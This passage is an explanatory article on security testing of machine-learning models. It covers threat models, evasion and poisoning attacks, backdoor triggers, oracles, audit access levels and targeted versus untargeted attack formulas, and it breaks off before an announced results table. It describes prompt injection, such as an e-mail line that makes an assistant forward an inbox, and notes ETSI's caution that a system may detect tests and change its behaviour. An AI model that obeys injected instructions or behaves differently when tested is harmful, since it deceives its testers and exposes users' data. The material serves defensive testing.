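# Security testing of machine-learning systems independently of model type, and the coverage of targeted and untargeted attacks

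## What a security test of a machine-learning system consists of

A security test of a machine-learning system consists of attempts to make the system fail in ways that would serve an attacker, and a record of which attempts worked. The systems range from decision trees that sort loan applications to neural networks that label photographs and language-model agents that read e-mail and run programs. Attackers also have different goals, such as getting a single message past a spam filter or making the whole filter useless. An organisation that runs many models would like one procedure for all of them. This is hard to provide because a decision tree and a language model have almost nothing in common internally, and an attack that fully achieves one goal may count as a failure against another.

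Research on such attacks predates the current generation of models. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, two groups showed in 2004 how spammers could craft messages that linear spam filters misclassify, and two more groups found an effective way to attack neural networks in 2013. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) reports that the CERT Coordination Center issued the first documented vulnerability note for a commercial machine-learning system in 2020.

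### The model and the attacker

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on classifiers. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels, such as "stop sign" for a photograph. Most classifiers compute a score for every label, which is a rough measure of confidence, and output the label with the highest score. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gives a photograph 0.90 for "stop", 0.06 for "speed limit 80" and the remaining 0.04 to other signs. An attack has to make a label other than "stop" score highest. A small alteration that lowers "stop" from 0.90 to 0.70 leaves the label unchanged, so only a tester who can see the scores can tell that the attack is getting closer to succeeding.

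The threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues classify the goals by the property under attack: availability (the system stops being usable), integrity (it gives wrong results) or privacy (it leaks information). The capabilities they list are control of the training data, with or without control of its labels; control of the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at the time of use; and query access, which means sending inputs and seeing the outputs. The attacker's knowledge ranges from nothing to every parameter of the model.

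A threat model for the traffic sign might specify that the attacker wants cars to misread one particular stop sign, can put stickers on it, cannot access the training data or the car's software, and can test photographs on a car of the same make. It would also set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change to the input that the test allows. A classifier that withstands stickers on 2% of the sign may fail when they cover 20%, so readers can learn very little from a result reported without its budget.

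### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face-recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Vassilev and colleagues list the case among real-world evasions. A poisoning attack changes the training data. For example, spammers can poison the next version of a filter that learns from user reports by opening many accounts and marking their own junk as "not spam". A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. For example, a door camera might recognise staff correctly for years but also admit any stranger who wears a certain badge, because someone secretly added pictures of that badge to the training set.

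Two further classes of attack extract information from a model without changing its behaviour. In model theft, or model extraction, a rival sends thousands of queries to a paid service and trains a cheaper copy on the answers. Inference about training data seeks information about the people in the data. One variant, membership inference, tries to determine whether a certain person's record was in the training set. If a clinic trained a model on its cancer patients, an outsider who can work this out learns that person's diagnosis.

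Prompt injection is specific to language models. The attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction, such as a line in an e-mail that causes an automatic assistant to forward the rest of the inbox. The attack is indirect when the text arrives through material that the model retrieves rather than from the person using it. The European standards organisation ETSI includes indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software in its standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues lists prompt injection under four attacker goals: availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Because the term describes a method of attack, a tester still has to specify the attacker's goal.

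Evasion attacks are untargeted or targeted, depending on what counts as success. An untargeted attack on the stop sign succeeds if the classifier outputs anything other than "stop". A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the label the attacker chose, such as "speed limit 80". The difference matters on the road because a car will probably slow down if its classifier outputs "yield" but may speed up if it outputs "speed limit 80". It also changes how many attacks count as successful, since an altered photograph that the model classifies as "yield" is a success in an untargeted test and a failure in one that targets "speed limit 80".

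### Technique, oracle and adequacy criterion

ETSI's technical report *Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) divides a test into three parts: techniques that generate the test cases, an oracle that gives a verdict on each case, and an adequacy criterion that measures how far the test has progressed and can be used to decide when to stop.

A test of the traffic-sign classifier runs in a loop. The tester starts with, say, 500 photographs of stop signs that the classifier labels correctly. The tester uses a technique to alter one of them within the budget ε, then runs the altered picture through the model under test. The oracle compares the output with the expected one. The tester repeats this with another alteration or another photograph until the adequacy criterion is met. In ETSI's usage, a test case has "passed" if it detected no vulnerability and "failed" if it found one, so a successful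 attack counts as a failed test case.

Some techniques come from ordinary software testing. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of mutated inputs and keeps those that trigger new behaviour. Other techniques are specific to machine learning. ETSI's overview lists twenty of these, twelve that need full knowledge of the model and eight that need none. It marks ten as targeted and ten as untargeted, but this division oversimplifies the methods. For example, the overview marks the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, as targeted, but the text gives both an untargeted formula, which pushes the input away from the true label, and a targeted one, which pulls it towards a chosen label.

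All twenty are evasion attacks, most of them developed on images. ETSI says that security testing should extend to the training data, but its catalogue has no techniques for poisoning, model theft or membership inference. ETSI also covers only the machine-learning component and not its integration with other software, which is a large omission for an agent that does damage through the tools it operates. The three-part division itself readily applies to these cases.

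A catalogue of published methods can also omit techniques that attackers use in practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. The researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

ETSI cautions that testers have to make sure the system's maker has not designed it to detect the test's adversarial examples and leave its normal mode of operation in response.

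To decide when to stop testing, testers of ordinary software can at least measure what share of the code their tests have run. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, compared traditional software testing with machine-learning testing and listed the adequacy criteria for machine learning as "unknown". ETSI has since collected several candidate criteria and warns against relying on them alone.

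### The oracle problem

A test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the program behaved correctly. The developer of a sorting routine, for example, knows what it should return for 3, 1, 2. Security testers often don't need to know the correct output, because a crash or corrupted memory indicates a problem in any program. But these signals miss some flaws, such as one that lets someone skip the login page without causing a crash. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) examined twelve testing systems that adapt to feedback and found that only two had an oracle made for security, while the others relied on signals such as crashes.

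A misread stop sign, like the skipped login, causes no crash. The classifier returns a valid label in the usual time, perhaps with a high score. The closest of ETSI's oracles to a crash is "not a number", a value that some programs return after an arithmetic error. Checking for it reveals faults in the implementation but would not detect a misreading caused by stickers on the sign.

Testing requires knowing the right answer, but people build learning systems largely for questions whose answers they do not already have. This is called the oracle problem. Zhang and colleagues give it as one reason why some regard machine-learning systems as "non-testable", and they blame unreliable oracles for the many false alarms among reported bugs. Companies usually buy the missing answers from labelling firms, which can be expensive. ETSI points out that systems that keep learning in use can produce different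 outputs for the same input on different days, so a verdict can go out of date. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) still lists the oracle problem among the major limitations of traditional testing for machine learning, along with the size of the problem domain.

Evasion tests avoid this problem. The tester takes an input whose label a person has already confirmed, changes it too little to alter the correct label, and requires the system to return the same label as before. This rule is a metamorphic relation, a known connection between the outputs for two inputs that a tester can check without knowing either output in advance. ETSI gives the example of the sine function, where a tester can check that sin(*x* + 2π) equals sin *x* without already knowing the value of sin *x*.

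The rule is reliable only when a small change to an input leaves its correct label unchanged. A faint blur does not change the correct label of a stop sign, but if a smudge turns the 8 on an 80 speed-limit sign into a 6, the correct label becomes "60". A test that counts "60" as a successful attack then reports a vulnerability that does not exist.

ETSI describes two other substitutes. In differential testing, a second system does the same task, and any disagreement between the two counts as a fault. The second system's own errors can cause false alarms and missed faults. ETSI notes elsewhere in the same document that adversarial inputs often transfer from one model to another. In a security test, both systems can therefore make the same error on an adversarial input, and the comparison will miss it. The other substitute, a statistical oracle, gives a probability instead of a verdict and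 helps when the tester knows how the data are distributed.

Targeted attacks are a little easier for the oracle to check. It only has to test whether the output is "speed limit 80", provided someone has confirmed that the photograph does not show that sign. Membership inference is easier still to check if the tester has the training set and can compare the attacker's guesses with it.

Exact oracles exist in narrow settings. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) concerns language models that explain decisions in a process with a complete mathematical description, which photographs and inboxes lack. A program called a model checker uses this description to compute the exact value of every available action, and the test compares the language model's answers with those values.

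When agents are tested, the oracle is often a program that inspects a database or file system after the run to determine what the agent did. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes faults in these programs, which go unnoticed because every test run uses the oracle but no test checks it. An oracle that computes the expected result by replaying a reference solution on a live database can return the correct value but leave the database in an unexpected state for the next program that reads it. The paper proposes adapting mutation testing, in which testers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them, by planting the faults in the oracle instead.

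### How it differs from accuracy tests and noise tests

An accuracy test draws inputs of the kind that the model will meet in use and counts the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues define the quantity that it estimates as

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,h(x)=c(x)\,]$$

where *D* is the distribution of future inputs, *h*(*x*) the label that the model outputs and *c*(*x*) the true label. A noise test adds a random disturbance to each input, such as camera grain, and counts again. Both results are averages over what chance delivers. A security test against evasion asks about every permitted change to an input:

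$$h(x')=h(x)\quad\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon$$

The double bars denote the size of the change, measured for instance as the largest change to any single pixel. Zhang and colleagues call this property local adversarial robustness.

A classifier can pass a random-noise test and still be vulnerable to attack. Suppose that one in ten million of the permitted changes to a photograph flips its label. A test with 10,000 random changes has about a 0.1% chance of hitting one of them, so the classifier will almost certainly pass. An attacker can instead use the classifier's scores or the model's internals to search directly for a change that works.

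High accuracy is no substitute for a security test either. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data, is among the more resilient defences that Vassilev and colleagues describe, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The model that is easier to attack could therefore score higher on an accuracy test. Their taxonomy does not cover errors that a model makes without an attacker's involvement, since these are defects rather than attacks.

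A tester tries only some of the permitted changes, so a test cannot show that a model withstands all of them unless a mathematical proof covers the rest. The usual summary figure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after every attack in the test. It is an upper bound on the share that the model would classify correctly under every permitted change, and adding another attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

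## What it means for a test to be independent of the model

Chen and Babar write that the field still lacks a single security test that works for every kind of model. Current testing practices, they say, do not generalise well from one type of model to another. They call for a model-agnostic framework and benchmark, meaning one that works without change on models of different types.

Chen and Babar begin their reasoning with recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence such as a sentence one step at a time. Researchers had extended a quality test for these networks to cover backdoors as well. But Chen and Babar expect testers to find it hard to adopt the available strategies for a generative adversarial network (GAN), for example to test it for membership inference. A GAN is a pair of networks that train against each other, with a generator that produces images and a discriminator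 that tries to tell them from real ones.

This example changes both the attack and the model. Part of the difficulty comes from the attack, because a backdoor test would not reveal whether a recurrent network leaks its training records either. The rest comes from the model, because a GAN's generator turns random numbers into a picture and assigns no label for an attacker to change.

### Process, interface, algorithm and measure

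Four parts of a test can be independent of the model: the process the tester follows, the software interface to the model, the attack algorithm and the measure of success. Only one of these parts may be independent in a given test, so readers need to check which parts the label "model-agnostic" refers to when it appears on a tool or guide.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is an example of a testing process that is independent of the model. OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, released version 1 in November 2025 and describes its methodology as "technology-agnostic". The guide sorts test cases into four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. A loan scorer and a chatbot each have all four layers, so a tester can work through the same headings for both.

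The testing process is the same for every system, but which tests apply depends on the system. OWASP lists 32 tests: fourteen for the application layer, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. The test for poisoned training sets applies to anything that learns from data. The test for prompt injection applies only to models that follow written instructions, and the test for hallucinations only to systems that make statements. OWASP's *AI security testing* has a separate list of threats to test for in generative AI, with prompt injection at the top.

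An interface is model-independent if attack code can call every model in the same way. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a Python library built on this idea. The tester puts the model in a wrapper, a piece of code that translates between the model's own commands and a standard set. The most important standard command is "predict", which takes a set of inputs and returns a table of scores with one row per input and one column per class. The toolbox has wrappers for nine machine-learning libraries, and another wrapper accepts any Python function.

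Some of the toolbox's seventeen attacks need more than "predict", so further interfaces supply gradients (how the output changes with each input value), the activations inside a neural network, or the list of trees in a tree-based model. The fast gradient sign method is unsuitable for decision trees because they have no useful gradients, and the toolbox's decision-tree attack can't be used on a neural network because it needs a tree. Nicolae and colleagues claim that their interface makes attack code independent of the framework used to train the model, which is a narrower property than independence from the model. It means that the same attack code can be used on an image network whether it was built in PyTorch or TensorFlow.

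Using the table of scores assumes that the model has classes to put in the columns, and a GAN's generator has none. A tester could fit a language model into the table by treating every possible next word as a class. But the test would then measure whether an attack changes the next word, while the owner wants to know whether the model will forward someone's inbox.

Microsoft's Counterfit is a command-line program that runs attacks from other collections, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, so its ready-made attacks have the same limits as theirs. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021) reported its release in May 2021. According to Microsoft, Counterfit began as a set of scripts, each written to attack one model, and grew into a general tool. Microsoft calls it environment-agnostic and model-agnostic, and more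 cautiously says that it "strives to be data agnostic". Microsoft says these attacks can be used to evade and steal models, but does not mention poisoning.

A common interface is still worth having. Microsoft surveyed 28 organisations before the release, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes an older framework in which the process and the measure can carry over between classifiers even when the algorithm does not. The designer first states a threat model and works out the best attack under it. The designer then models how this attack would change the data, builds training and test sets to match, and trains and scores the classifier in the usual way. Biggio and colleagues applied these steps to spam filtering, biometric authentication and network intrusion detection.

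The steps do not depend on the type of classifier because the attack enters through the data. For each class *Y* (legitimate or malicious), the framework treats the inputs *X* as a mixture:

$$p(X\mid Y)=p(X\mid Y,A{=}T)\,p(A{=}T\mid Y)+p(X\mid Y,A{=}F)\,p(A{=}F\mid Y)$$

Here *A* is true (*T*) if the attacker manipulated the sample and false (*F*) otherwise. If attackers control a fifth of all spam, manipulated messages make up a fifth of the spam in the test set, and ordinary spam makes up the rest. Any classifier can be tested on this set.

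In the spam example, Biggio and colleagues compared eight filters. They used two kinds of classifier, a linear support vector machine and logistic regression, each with four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. They trained the filters on 10,000 e-mails and tested them on the next 10,000. Both classifiers add up a weight *w* for every word that occurs in the message, plus a constant, and accept the message as legitimate if the total is below zero. The simulated spammer knows all the weights and can insert or disguise up to *n*<sub>max</sub> words, so the best attack solves

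$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_i w_i x'_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i |x'_i-x_i|\le n_{\max}$$

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if word *i* occurs in the original message and 0 if it does not, and *x*′ is the altered message. The solution is simple. The spammer goes through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring the sign, disguises those that count towards "spam" and inserts those that count towards "legitimate". Suppose a message has a total of +4. Disguising "winner", with a weight of +2.5, brings it down to +1.5, and inserting "meeting", with a weight of −1.8, brings it to −0.3. The filter now accepts the message after two changes.

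Without an attack, the eight filters performed about equally well, so an accuracy test gave no reason to prefer one. All of them got worse as the spammer changed more words, and every spam message got through after between 30 and 50 changes, depending on the filter.

A designer could put a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, through the same four steps and score it on the same scale. The attack would have to change, because it uses word weights and a forest has none. The designer might substitute one of the attacks that need only the model's outputs. If the substitute is weaker, that alone will make the forest look safer than the linear filters, so a comparison between model types is fair only to the extent that the attacks are equally strong.

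Measures of success have a similar problem. A tester can compute an attack success rate for any model once the attacker's goal is clear, but two equal rates can mean different things. If one attack succeeds on 40% of road signs by altering each pixel slightly, and another succeeds on 40% of loan applications by altering three fields, the changes are measured in different units, so the percentages do not show which system is at greater risk. Some measures also work for only one type of model. One of the four robustness metrics in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for example, is a verification method for ensembles of decision trees.

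### The ladder of access

The attacks available to a tester depend on how much of the model the tester can see. It helps to think of access as a ladder with five rungs:

- **Labels.** The tester sees only the final answer, such as "stop". The tester can try out altered photographs, or prepare them on a surrogate model (one that the tester builds or borrows for the purpose) and see whether they also work here.
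- **Scores.** The tester also sees the score for each label and can follow an attack's progress before the label changes.
- **Gradients.** The tester can calculate how a small change to each input value would move the scores. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so testing them one at a time would take at least that many queries. A network's gradient gives the same information in one calculation.
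- **Weights.** The tester can inspect what happens inside the model and can train it further, for instance to find out whether it has harmful abilities that it does not normally show.
- **Training data.** The tester can search for planted examples or check which records the model learned from.

Attackers try to move up through the same levels of access. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists gaining access to a model as a separate tactic, with levels up to full knowledge of the internals.

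The last rung is really a separate kind of access rather than a higher level. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation techniques by the access they require. It puts training data under "outside-the-box" access, together with source code, documentation and the developer's own test results, so an auditor who has all the weights still cannot evaluate the data. A hospital might let a tester examine the patient records used to train a diagnostic model but withhold the weights, or do the opposite.

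Casper and colleagues also use three older terms for a tester's access to a model. Black-box access lets the tester send inputs and analyse outputs, grey-box access adds some information about the internals, and white-box access gives full access to the model. They add "de facto white-box" access, which lets the tester run any computation on the model but not copy its parameters.

These terms do not match the rungs well. Casper and colleagues count the probabilities behind a language model's choice of words as grey-box information, but Nicolae and colleagues' basic wrapper for black-box attacks returns class probabilities. Two tests called "black-box" can therefore differ by a whole rung, so a report is clearer if it says "labels only" or "labels and scores".

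### What four kinds of model offer

The ladder describes what a tester may see, but some models lack certain rungs. The table compares four models, first from the outside and then with full access.

| Model under test | What an outsider sees | What full access adds | Tests that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest that sorts loan applications | A label, often with the share of trees that voted for it | Every tree and its thresholds, but no useful gradient | Gradient attacks; prompt injection |
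| Image network that labels road signs | A label, often with a score for each class | Gradients, weights and activations | Attacks on tree thresholds; prompt injection |
| GAN that produces faces | A new image | Gradients, weights and, if the developer kept it, the discriminator | Tests that count misclassified inputs; prompt injection |
| Language model that answers e-mail | Text, sometimes with a probability for each word or part of a word | Weights, activations, and gradients for the numbers that represent each word | Tests with a fixed list of labels; tests with a budget in pixel values |

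A random forest has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps. One tree might check whether an applicant earns more than 30,000 a year. Raising the stated income from 42,000 to 42,001 doesn't change the output, and neither does almost any other small change, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a wrapper that estimates gradients from predictions, but for a forest it would mostly return zeros unless its steps were large enough to cross a threshold.

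The GAN is hard to test because no output is the correct one. The service also usually picks the random numbers that the GAN takes as input, so an outsider has no input to alter. If the developer replaces the GAN with a generator that takes a written description, an outsider can attack it through the text. The list of tests therefore depends on the whole system as well as on the kind of network inside it.

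An attacker controls the input to a language model, but can't change text by arbitrarily small amounts. Evasion tests usually assume that a small change to the input preserves the correct answer. That assumption is unreliable for text, because changing one letter can turn "now" into "not" and reverse an instruction. Tests built on labels do apply when the model chooses from a list, such as when it marks each e-mail as "urgent" or "not urgent".

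Tests for poisoning, model theft and membership inference apply to all four models, but the tester has to adapt them. For instance, a membership test on a classifier can use its scores, but the GAN doesn't output any, so the tester needs some other sign that it has memorised a face.

### Why model-independent and black-box are different ideas

Running the model and observing its output is the one operation that all four models in the table allow. Tests that work on every type of model therefore tend to be black-box tests, and it is easy to use the two terms interchangeably. But "black-box" describes what the tester can see, while "model-independent" describes the range of models on which the test works. All four combinations exist:

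| | Works on many types of model | Works on one type of model |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs only outputs** | Altering an input at random and checking whether the label changes | Sending a chatbot an e-mail that contains hidden instructions |
| **Needs more than outputs** | Adding poisoned examples to the training set and retraining | Reading the thresholds of a decision tree to find the cheapest change |

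The hidden-instruction test requires no inside knowledge of the model, but it can't be applied to a random forest, which doesn't follow instructions. The poisoning test works on nearly any model that learns from examples, but the tester needs the training data and permission to retrain the model, which few outsiders get.

A "model-agnostic" test may still need access to a model's internals, and a "black-box" test may work only on some models, so a buyer has to ask both what access a test needs and which models it works on. A company that owns all its models can use one procedure for all of them without restricting it to outputs. The procedure can use gradients where a model has them and tree thresholds where it does not.

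### Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

Outside auditors often cannot choose what access they get to a model. Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that, as far as was publicly known, external audits of leading proprietary systems had relied on black-box access and limited documentation, such as the short summaries called model cards. Calls for audits, they added, often did not specify the form of access. They argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

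Part of their argument is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Methods that rely on such guesses have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), adversarial inputs and backdoors. For instance, an auditor who does not know about the badge that fools the door camera could show the camera thousands of faces and never trigger the backdoor.

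Black-box access also prevents the auditor from examining the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the auditor cannot tell whether the model itself refused or a filter blocked an answer the model would have given. The difference matters if someone later uses the model without the filter.

Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results can mislead. The choice of queries biases the outcome, and a developer who knows the queries can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, an auditor can run stronger and more efficient attacks, study how the model arrives at an answer, and train it further to look for dormant abilities.

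Developers worry that such access would leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard: programming interfaces that let auditors run computations without copying the model, secure rooms for the work, and legal agreements like those other industries use for audits. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

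In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) are more favourable to black-box access, which they consider the minimum every auditor should have. One of their reasons is that a system's outputs are definitely evidence about that system. If a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, the outputs show it, whereas a skewed training set only suggests that the tool might do so. Black-box audits also protect trade secrets, cost less, and can be run before release and on hypothetical cases.

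Another reason Cen and Alur give is that the audit does not depend on the model. If a developer replaces a random forest with a neural network, the auditor can use the same queries and does not have to design a new audit. Cen and Alur consider this necessary for auditing at scale, since nobody can tailor a procedure to every AI system.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have limits. An auditor cannot tell from a system's outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and the outputs may not explain enough for someone who wants to take legal action. To decide how much more access an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, and sets an acceptable rate of false alarms. The party that disputes the presumption bears the burden of proof,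 as in court. The auditor then uses statistics to work out what evidence could overturn the presumption, which may show that queries are sufficient or that more access is needed.

Cen and Alur also want more than black-box access in some cases, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears. The access an auditor needs depends largely on whether they are estimating an average or looking for a rare failure. A test with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants would clearly show a gap of ten percentage points in a hiring tool's decisions, but it would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Security testing is mostly a search for rare failures, so the objections of Casper and colleagues matter more there than in an audit for bias.

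However, tests that use more access to a model are less independent of its type. Gradient attacks suit neural networks and threshold attacks suit decision trees, so each type of model needs its own tests and people who know how to run them. An organisation with many models can run a shared set of output-only tests on all of them and add specialised tests where a failure would be serious. Casper and colleagues also ask auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a test that found no weaknesses used 500 queries or a search with the model's gradients.

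## Targeted and untargeted goals, and how success is defined

Once a tester has access to a model, the attacker's goal has to become a rule that marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For a classifier, the rule involves an input *x*, its true label *y*, the label *h*(*x*) that the classifier outputs, and the budget ε. An untargeted attack succeeds if it finds an altered input *x*′ with

$$\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad h(x')\ne y$$

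For a targeted attack, the tester picks a wrong label *t* beforehand, and the attack succeeds only if

$$\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad h(x')=t$$

Both rules refer only to inputs and labels, so they apply to a random forest as well as to a neural network. The limit on the size of the change can also be replaced by another restriction. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware, where the change need not be small but the altered program must evade the detector and still do its harm.

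Targeted and untargeted success are the same for a malware detector with only two labels, because any malicious file not labeled "malicious" is labeled "benign". The tester still has to choose which class to start from. Carlini and colleagues note that defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

Researchers also disagree about which inputs to count. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it mislabel 400 of those. The success rate is 50% if the test counts only the photographs the classifier originally labelled correctly, but 60% if it counts all 1,000 and treats every wrong label after the attack as a success. Carlini and colleagues mention a third convention, under which an attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's output at all, even if the change corrects a mistake.

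### From a goal to a loss function

An attack that uses gradients needs a number to raise or lower. A label doesn't provide one, so the attack uses a loss function, which measures how far the classifier's output is from a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that label's score. The photograph that scores 0.90 for "stop" and 0.06 for "speed limit 80" has a loss of about 0.11 for "stop" and 2.81 for "speed limit 80". An untargeted attack tries to raise the loss for "stop", while an attack that targets "speed limit 80" tries to lower the loss for that label.

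The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. ETSI gives the untargeted version as

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

and the targeted version as

$$x'=x-\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

Here *L* is the loss, and each entry of its gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>*L* is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. The method uses only the sign of each entry and changes every pixel value by the full budget ε. If the gradient of the loss for "stop" is (0.8, −0.3, 0.1) for three pixel values and ε is 0.02, the untargeted attack changes them by +0.02, −0.02 and +0.02. If the gradient of the loss for "speed limit 80" is (0.5, 0.2, −0.4), the targeted attack changes them by −0.02, −0.02 and +0.02.

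A targeted attack changes both the label and the plus or minus sign in the formula. A tester who changed the plus to a minus but kept the true label would usually make the classifier more confident that the image shows a stop sign.

In theory, an untargeted attack is never harder than a targeted one, because any label that satisfies the targeted attack also satisfies the untargeted one. Carlini and colleagues report that, in practice, running a targeted attack for each wrong class can work better than running a single untargeted attack. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the right answer, whereas targeted attacks raise its confidence in a particular wrong one. These objectives differ, so a search that gets stuck with one may succeed with the other.

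Cross-entropy has another drawback as a guide to success. A score of 0.40 for "stop" gives the same loss whether the next label has 0.35, so that the attack has failed, or 0.45, so that it has succeeded. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, avoid this with a function that compares one label's score with the best of the others:

$$\Omega(x)=f_k(x)-\max_{l\ne k}f_l(x)$$

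where *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) is the score for label *l*. For an untargeted attack, *k* is the true label and the attacker minimises Ω. For a targeted attack, *k* is the chosen wrong label and the attacker maximises it. In both cases the attack succeeds when Ω crosses zero.

For the stop-sign photograph, the untargeted function starts at 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84 and the targeted function at −0.84. Suppose an alteration changes the scores to 0.50 for "yield", 0.30 for "stop" and 0.20 for "speed limit 80". The untargeted function is now 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, so the untargeted attack has succeeded. The targeted function is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, so the targeted attack has not yet succeeded, and the score for "speed limit 80" must now exceed the score for "yield".

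An attack can stop as soon as its objective crosses zero or continue until it has used up its budget. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recommend continuing when the purpose is a security test, because a real attacker would rather make the model confidently wrong than make the smallest possible change to the input. They think minimal changes are better for studying how sensitive a model is. Minimal changes also make it possible to compare targeted and untargeted goals exactly.

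### The nearest wrong class

Let *d*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier output the wrong label *t*, and let *d*(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that makes it output any wrong label. An altered input with a wrong label has exactly one such label. The inputs that count as untargeted successes are therefore the successes for the first wrong label, plus those for the second, and so on through all of them. The smallest change in the combined collection must be the smallest one in some part of it:

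$$d(x)=\min_{t\ne y}d_t(x)$$

The smallest untargeted change is the smallest targeted change over all wrong classes. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe an untargeted attack as more efficient, but often less accurate, than running a targeted attack for each wrong class and keeping the closest result.

If no change within the budget produces a wrong label, none produces a particular wrong label such as "speed limit 80", so resistance to untargeted attacks implies resistance to every targeted attack at the same budget. Resistance to attacks aimed at one target, or even at most targets, doesn't imply resistance to untargeted attacks. A classifier may resist every attempt to make it output "speed limit 80" and still output "yield" after a tiny change. A tester could infer untargeted resistance from targeted tests only if the classifier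 withstood them for every wrong label.

Suppose a classifier knows three signs, and a tester has somehow found the exact distances for four photographs of stop signs:

| Photograph | Distance to "yield" | Distance to "speed limit 80" | Nearest wrong label | Farthest wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

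With a budget of 0.65, an untargeted attack succeeds on photographs 1, 2 and 3 out of four, a success rate of 75%. Three of the eight possible targeted attacks, two per photograph, succeed, so the success rate averaged over targets is 37.5%. If the attacker must reach the harder label for each photograph, the rate is 0%. The classifier, the photographs and the budget are the same in all three cases. At a budget of 0.9, the rates become 100%, 75% and 50%.

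The gap between untargeted and targeted success rates can be much wider when there are more classes. The untargeted rate is at least the targeted average and at most that average multiplied by the number of wrong classes. If a classifier has 1,000 classes and an attacker can make it assign exactly one wrong label to each photograph, untargeted attacks always succeed, but the average success rate over the 999 possible targets is about 0.1%. A reader who saw only the targeted average would think the classifier almost invulnerable.

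These relations hold for the true smallest distances, which a tester rarely knows, because a real attack finds a change that works but not necessarily the smallest one. If the untargeted attack in a test needs a larger change than a targeted attack on the same input, it has missed a smaller change that works, and the tester should use the smaller figure.

### Best, average and worst-case targets

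A tester who runs targeted attacks has to choose which wrong label to aim for. Carlini and Wagner use three rules. In the average case, they pick the target at random from the wrong labels. In the best case, they attack every wrong label and report the one that was easiest to reach, and in the worst case they report the hardest. "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. The best case gives the same result as an untargeted attack but takes more attacks to obtain. The three rates in the stop-sign example correspond to the best, average and worst case.

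Carlini and Wagner tried their own attacks and several older ones on Inception v3, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They used 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly. An attack counted as a success however large a change it made to the image. The table gives the average change among successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

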